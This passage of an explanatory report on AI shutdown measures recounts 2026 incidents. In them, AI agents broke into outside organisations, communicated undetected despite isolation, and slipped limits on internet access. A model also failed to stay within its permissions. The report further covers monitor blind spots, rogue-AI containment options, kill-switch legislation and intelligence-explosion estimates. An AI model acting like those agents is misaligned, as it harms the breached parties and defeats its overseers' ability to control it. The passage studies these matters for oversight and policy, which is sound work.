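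- **Disable the address book.** The domain name system translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the easiest part to reach. But many computers keep local copies of the records, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could use the numerical addresses directly and might not need the names at all.
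- **Disconnect the cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Cutting off the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would remain. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which Vermeer considers physically impossible in any useful time.

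Interfering with internet routing or domain names might shut down most of the internet for a while. But industrial control systems, finance, public safety and the armed forces all depend on the internet, so a shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm. The shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

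Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into computers and adapt faster than the rogue AI. The defenders would have one important advantage, because they could give a hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal.

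The main obstacle is controlling the specialised AI. Restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI safe might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, but without them it could become a second rogue AI. A kill switch for the vermin could also be a liability, because the rogue AI might discover and use it. Vermeer regards that switch as optional, since the priority would be to impede the rogue AI and clean up later. Specialised AI would damage infrastructure less than the other two options, and he thinks it is more likely to work, but it remains highly speculative.

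He suggests using the three in layers, with specialised AI first, an internet shutdown second and the pulse last. The order matters because a defensive AI that spreads through the internet can't reach new machines after a shutdown, and a pulse could destroy the computers it runs on. He thinks even all three together might not be enough.

This study is preliminary and leaves out options such as cutting power to data centres locally, which would probably be part of any real response. Its pessimistic conclusions apply to what one country could do suddenly and alone. Vermeer thinks that if governments planned together beforehand, other responses could become available, including rapid local and national shutdowns. He and Heitzenrater also argue that physical limits could support practical safeguards prepared before a crisis.

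### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Before using any of these measures, a government would have to know that it was dealing with a rogue AI. RAND tested how officials might respond when they didn't know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025.

Across the four runs, 50 players acted as senior members of the United States National Security Council advising the president. Seven were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied widely between runs, with only one player from government in the third and only players from government in the fourth.

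In the opening turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

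The players' advice in the opening turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker could rule out the response that was needed.

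Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures could give investigators more time, but they wouldn't settle what to do about China.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could organise such a shutdown. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to ask for that help. The players considered counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic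 pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn.

That last judgement is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go, because RAND wrote the scenario so that the AI had already spread everywhere. The players also had only two hours and no preparation. The AI followed a prepared story and didn't respond to their decisions, so the exercise couldn't test whether any shutdown would work. Four runs also can't show how likely such an attack is. Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential*, so its agreement with his study of last resorts is not fully independent support.

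An exercise like this is useful mainly for showing what experienced people find they are missing. The difficulty over China is credible because quite different groups of players ran into it every time, although the scenario made uncertainty about the attacker central. For future runs, Smith and colleagues are considering giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If players still disagreed about what to shut down, identifying the attacker faster would be less valuable than the researchers had hoped.

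## What the stops and shutdown proposals of 2026 showed

The players in RAND's exercise had to respond to an invented attack, but in the summer of 2026 two AI companies learned that their own agents had broken into real organisations. The closest things so far to field tests of a kill switch came that year, when those companies and the United States government each stopped some advanced models or the work on them.

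### Four incidents and when people found out

In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, they communicated for several days without anybody noticing, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

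Two more incidents involved OpenAI. In June, agents got into a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. In September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When someone disclosed it | What the developer stopped |
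|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | The agents, and later some training |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | Possibly part of the reason for the September pause |
| Anthropic's breaches during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Some tests and some training |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | The run, then most work on its top models |

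OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack had ended, so the attack didn't end because OpenAI decided to shut down a rogue system. The company took at least six weeks to learn of the Medicare access, and the government heard about it 84 days after it happened. Anthropic's earliest breach seems to have gone unnoticed for more than two months. No company found and disclosed a problem within days until September.

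Four cases are too few for an average, and they are not a fair sample. Both companies searched harder after July, which turned up old incidents and lengthened the recorded delays. But the incidents that take longest to discover are missing from the table because nobody has discovered them yet.

Less dramatic problems are also easy to miss. Miller reports in *Cyber security* that when the company HelmGuard began to monitor its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed outside software without approval. One had tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The agents did these things 50 to 100 steps into a task, where Miller thinks nobody would have looked. This is one firm's account of its own agents, but it fits the larger cases.

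### Faster alarms

A company can't use a switch until somebody knows there is a reason to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Scribner reports that staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

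OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually happen without a human decision. That would deal with Hinton's worry that an AI could talk people out of using the switch, but it would also remove the people who might notice that the monitor had made a mistake.

OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the 30-minute rule would have left plenty of time. But OpenAI had already studied this attack when it made the claim, and the system may not catch a new one as early. KataGo learned to beat the attacks it had trained against but kept losing to new ones.

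Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks for its model Claude Opus 4.6, ran its monitoring on them ten times, and published the results. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, caught 12 some of the time, and never caught the other 20.

The monitor missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials, though on these figures it caught at least 23% of the attacks in an average trial. If each trial had given an independent 23% chance of catching each attack, the probability of missing an attack ten times in a row would have been 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, and only about 3 of the 40 would have escaped every time. The monitor evidently has blind spots that running it repeatedly doesn't remove, so Anthropic would need a different kind of check to cover them.

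An AI that knew the blind spots could keep its actions within them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Other companies sell switches to businesses that use agents. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can apply only to systems that check those credentials.

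### What the companies stopped

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused training in the riskier simulated settings, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

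OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September it stopped the affected training run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer, presumably including the Medicare access. The Press Trust of India gave the 20 September training run as the trigger. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

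OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, so it withheld one product while staying in the market.

Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and its rivals mostly carried on. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a test version of a new model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, less than a week after OpenAI's second pause became public. Meta did delay a model over safety concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

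Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI companies that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that the fear of slowing down alone is exaggerated, since two leading companies paused without a general agreement. But they did so briefly or in part, and after embarrassing incidents.

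### A stop ordered by a government

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). It therefore cut off all its customers from both models, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

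Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight the same night, so disabling the models took hours at most. The shutdown lasted 19 days. Anthropic added safeguards, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the order on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

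This is good evidence that a government can quickly make one company withdraw a product. It is also evidence that a switch can do more than its user intended, because the company had no way to cut off only the people named in the order. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't judge whether it was justified. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

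The stops of 2026 were also easy because they didn't require the model's cooperation. A company pauses training mostly by not starting the next run, and withdraws a product by no longer answering customers' requests. All the stops concerned work on machines or accounts that the company controlled, which is Abbass's easiest level. They show that a company can stop and resume, but they have little bearing on Russell's objection, which concerns a running machine that has prepared for someone to try to switch it off.

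A company will be more willing to stop if it can undo the decision three weeks later, and false alarms then do less harm. But a stop that people can reverse so easily has no lasting effect unless they use the time to fix something. In June they added safeguards to two models, which did nothing about models from other companies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. They wanted companies to have a working switch and the government to have clear power to order its use. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

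The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require a company to keep the technical ability to stop its AI system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. This would apply to a company that offers a system to others, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and could revise these definitions every year.

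The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, though, the Secretary would have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
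- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

Only the second kind requires that someone was harmed, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster. The last kind is so broad that an agent that skips a code review, as HelmGuard's did, might qualify. The main protection against overuse is that any order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

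A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that had earned only the minimum of $500 million could owe all of it after 25 days. The company would also have to preserve its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that a shutdown could be reversed.

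The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic's breaches also began in tests, and the September incident happened during training. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which agents have left once they attack a real company. But an unreleased model might also fail the bill's revenue test, because it has no customers and no revenue from the previous year. Read literally, that test could exclude a model in its first year on sale too, unless "technology" means a company's whole family of models. The Secretary could fix these gaps by rule, but they matter because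 people know least about new models.

The delays in discovery are another weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, however long it took to find out. If the rule had applied to the Medicare access, OpenAI's report of 10 September would have been on time only if the company had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. A deadline like this can shorten the time between a company finding out and the government finding out, but not the time the company takes to discover the incident.

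Supporters don't generally present the bill as a master switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, argues that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning customers will trust companies that can control their agents. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter rules, calls the bill a great step but says the risk of extinction from superintelligence needs more work. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

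The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes the opposite view. One risk is that someone could seize the switch for a widely used system and shut down the hospitals and businesses that rely on that system. This is a good reason to protect the switch well and have backups, but a weaker reason to go without a switch, because companies already need some way to turn off their own servers.

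President Trump opposes binding limits on AI. In September he rejected calls for guardrails and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. He also says that people will "always have something to stop" rogue robots, and imagines "a little gear". The bill's supporters don't share that confidence, because no law requires companies to keep such a mechanism. His administration's order in June worked because Anthropic was able and willing to obey it.

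On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted a vote before the new Congress meets in January. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar was also in committee. It would ban superintelligence and let a new department order dangerous systems to be disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

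### California and Britain

California has so far only asked for advice. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the creation of an expert panel to draft AI safety guidelines for the state. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई किल स्विच* reports that the panel will consider ways to immediately stop dangerous behaviour by very advanced AI, including a kill switch. An advantage of the order is that experts can examine whether a switch would work before anyone legislates for one.

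In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the Labour MP proposed "last-resort powers" for a minister to shut down data centres, or AI systems that run in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* adds that data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. They could challenge an order in the High Court, and would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before reopening. The exercises are a valuable part of the proposal because RAND's players struggled to improvise a shutdown.

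Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September, arguing that the government had no clear legal authority to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government said "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the country would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government preferred to make companies responsible for safety, strengthen cyber defences and rely on its AI Security Institute to study the risks.

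Clement-Jones had asked for an emergency power over systems within Britain's reach. Such a power could be useful if an agent were attacking a hospital from a data centre in Leeds, even though, as the government said, a British switch can't control AI worldwide. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who supported Sobel's amendment, gave the example of criminals using British data centres for cyberattacks. The government's point rules out securing humanity's future with one British switch, but neither amendment proposed that. A better objection is that British organisations depend heavily on models from abroad. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* makes the related point that firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

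The government later moved some way towards its critics by proposing its own amendment on 19 October. It was intended to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refuse. She objects that Parliament had little time to examine it, and fears that companies will delay releases in Britain, where they had already released 7% of models later than in the United States or not at all.

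By late November, the bill MPs were debating included a clause that would let the government gather information after an incident in which people lose "oversight or control" of an AI agent. One MP asked what sort of incident this would cover, but the minister had no example ready and said he might need to reply by letter. Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", since many businesses have never monitored their agents. Companies would still report near misses only if they chose to.

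## Whether measured AI progress shows a turning point

The intelligence explosion is the most precisely specified threshold proposed for AI, because economists have written it as an equation and can try to measure its terms. Hinton and Bengio backed the September 2026 warning about this threshold, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors, who also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, define an explosion as AI-driven research compressing years of advances into months or less.

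Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that top AI developers believe they have reached the singularity, which it defines as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". That definition is easy to meet, since AI already writes code for its successors and better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips. But for an intelligence explosion, AI has to speed up research by more than the dwindling supply of easy improvements slows it down.

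### How the feedback loop works

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. If the software becomes twice as good, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles.

If *r* is 2, one doubling of quality requires the total effort so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. But twice as many researchers are doing the work, so it takes only 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. In general:

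length of a doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × length of the previous doubling

| *r* | Each doubling takes | If the first takes 12 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months | the whole series ends in about 41 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 months | steady growth |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96 months | progress fades |

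Above the threshold of *r* = 1, the model fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, which can't happen in reality. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits. But the model can still be informative before then. With *r* = 2, the first four doublings take 31 months and the next four take less than eight.

Curves like this have misled people before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population was still finite a month before that date, when Li, Gao and colleagues recalled the forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026).

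### Estimates of *r* and the bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so progress would accelerate in all three. However, the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would fade.

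Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. They calculate that each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

They use a more general formula, in which each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and *r* = λ/β. On average, β is 1.01 and λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The threshold would be the same, but people would have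 six more months after crossing it.

The estimates could be too high or too low. They come from years in which companies were also adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on the extra computing power. But they mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run. Ho and Whitfill also used a crude measure of research effort, the number of people who published papers in a field.

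The simple model also leaves out most of what could slow the loop down. AI research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. A laboratory that has enough chips for 100 large experiments a week can still run only 100 after it adds a million AI researchers, although it may choose them better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if extra thinking can't replace experiments, software alone produces an intelligence explosion only when each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause one too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that studies of AI software and older industries have found no such effect. The evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments is inconclusive.

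Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own attempts in mathematics and coding and learn from which ones succeed, but biology experiments take time however good the model is.

A training run can take three months or more, and an improvement doesn't help with research until a company has put it to use. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time". He argues that it is pivotal but neglected, and that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

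Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which any fixed delay, however short, rules out infinite growth in finite time. But growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and *r* at about 1.39, the total number of doublings eventually doubles every six months or so. At that rate, software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved about a millionfold half a year later. The difference between this and infinite growth may not matter much to people trying to keep up.

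The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 27 October 2026), replaces *r* with two numbers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power. Neither is enough alone. Efficiency can't make up for missing capability, just as no number of first-year students could replace one outstanding researcher, and as capability grows, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

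Capability and efficiency have separate returns, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion in the real world.

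The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the slowest-improving fifth of simulations produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest-improving fifth.

### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time at about four months.

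METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. A correction to METR's method in March had already cut recent estimates by up to 20%. The measure therefore can't show whether progress sped up again during 2026.

Extrapolations depend on the doubling time. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings. Starting from a model evaluated in March 2026, a successor would reach that horizon by early 2027 if each doubling takes three months, or by early 2028 if each takes seven.

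Even the faster rate would not show that AI had passed *r* = 1. The doubling time would keep falling in an explosion, but it has fallen only once, from about seven months to three or four.

The Epoch Capabilities Index looks more like a single step up in the rate of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, produces the index by combining many test results into one score. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Growth has stayed at roughly that pace since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

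A straight line on this index doesn't prove that feedback is weak. A point is an arbitrary unit, and the latest points may add more to research than earlier ones did. Companies have also been rapidly increasing their staff and computing power, so nobody knows what the line would look like if those inputs stopped growing.

Measures of who does the research have changed much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic's newer index tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings behind the index, which is a reason for some caution.

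Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, making progress only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. This is only a rough guide, because AI also helps with the research that people lead, but it explains why a steep rise in automation need not produce a steep rise in the speed of progress.

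Finding new improvements may be harder to automate than writing code. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder, a news site, reports that each further 1% gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and the models made only small contributions. Repeating the test with newer models would be worthwhile.

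Cunningham and colleagues attempt to measure the whole loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

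The 9% is an average over more than a year and is probably too high, since it relies on engineers' own estimates of their productivity. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, each point would have corresponded to about 4%.

But the 15% requirement is also uncertain, because it assumes that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and no other changes, the requirement falls to just under 8%, so a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. The best available calculation suggests that AI has not crossed the threshold, but a plausible change to one input would reverse that conclusion.

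### Company thresholds that trigger precautions

AI companies also set their own thresholds, which are supposed to trigger precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are, with "Critical" above "High". In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September.

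OpenAI responded by restricting the release. Two days later it began supplying Astra to selected organisations, and it planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

The threshold had an effect, but it was hardly a decisive moment. OpenAI defined the level, judged when Astra had reached it and chose the response. Its rivals did not have to follow. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that also holds for hacking, anyone could download a model with similar abilities in early 2027, and no company could withdraw it. The restriction would then have given defenders a few months to repair their software.

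Restricting a release also would not stop the feedback loop, because the loop would run on models that a company uses internally. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside knew.

A company can also change what its thresholds trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company did pause some training that summer, but it no longer had a general commitment to do so. A commitment that depends on having a lead is weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to take risks.

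### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree by decades. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, estimates that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI has an even chance of completing. If that pace continued from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a year by the second half of 2028. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

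The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with good forecasting records), reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The definitions explain part of the gap. The institute's forecasters predict AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while METR tests mostly software tasks. But the institute says recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

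Few of these forecasts concern acceleration itself. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would become three times as fast by 2029.

### Whether anyone would notice the crossing

The threshold is a property of the feedback loop, so nobody can determine it from a model's test scores. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into research with how quickly further research gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

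A company can make rapid progress with a number below 1 if it spends heavily, and progress can be slow even when the number is above 1. For example, if each cycle multiplied the effect of an improvement by 1.05, the effect would be only about 1.6 times as large after ten cycles, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary period of good progress.

The crossing may not happen inside a single company. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would, because the total is 1.1. To detect this, someone would need figures from both companies and a rough idea of how much they learn from each other.

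Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could recognise an explosion. This observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting rate and the exact acceleration to look for. The observer waits until the chance of mistaking steady growth for an explosion, or the reverse, is at most 5%. In the table, the time left is the time until the model reaches infinity.

| Each improvement makes the software | Improvements needed | Average wait | Average time left |
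|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. The observer learns of the explosion with most of the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few breakthroughs. A real observer would do worse, because outsiders see new models and test scores rather than every improvement, and don't know in advance what acceleration to expect.

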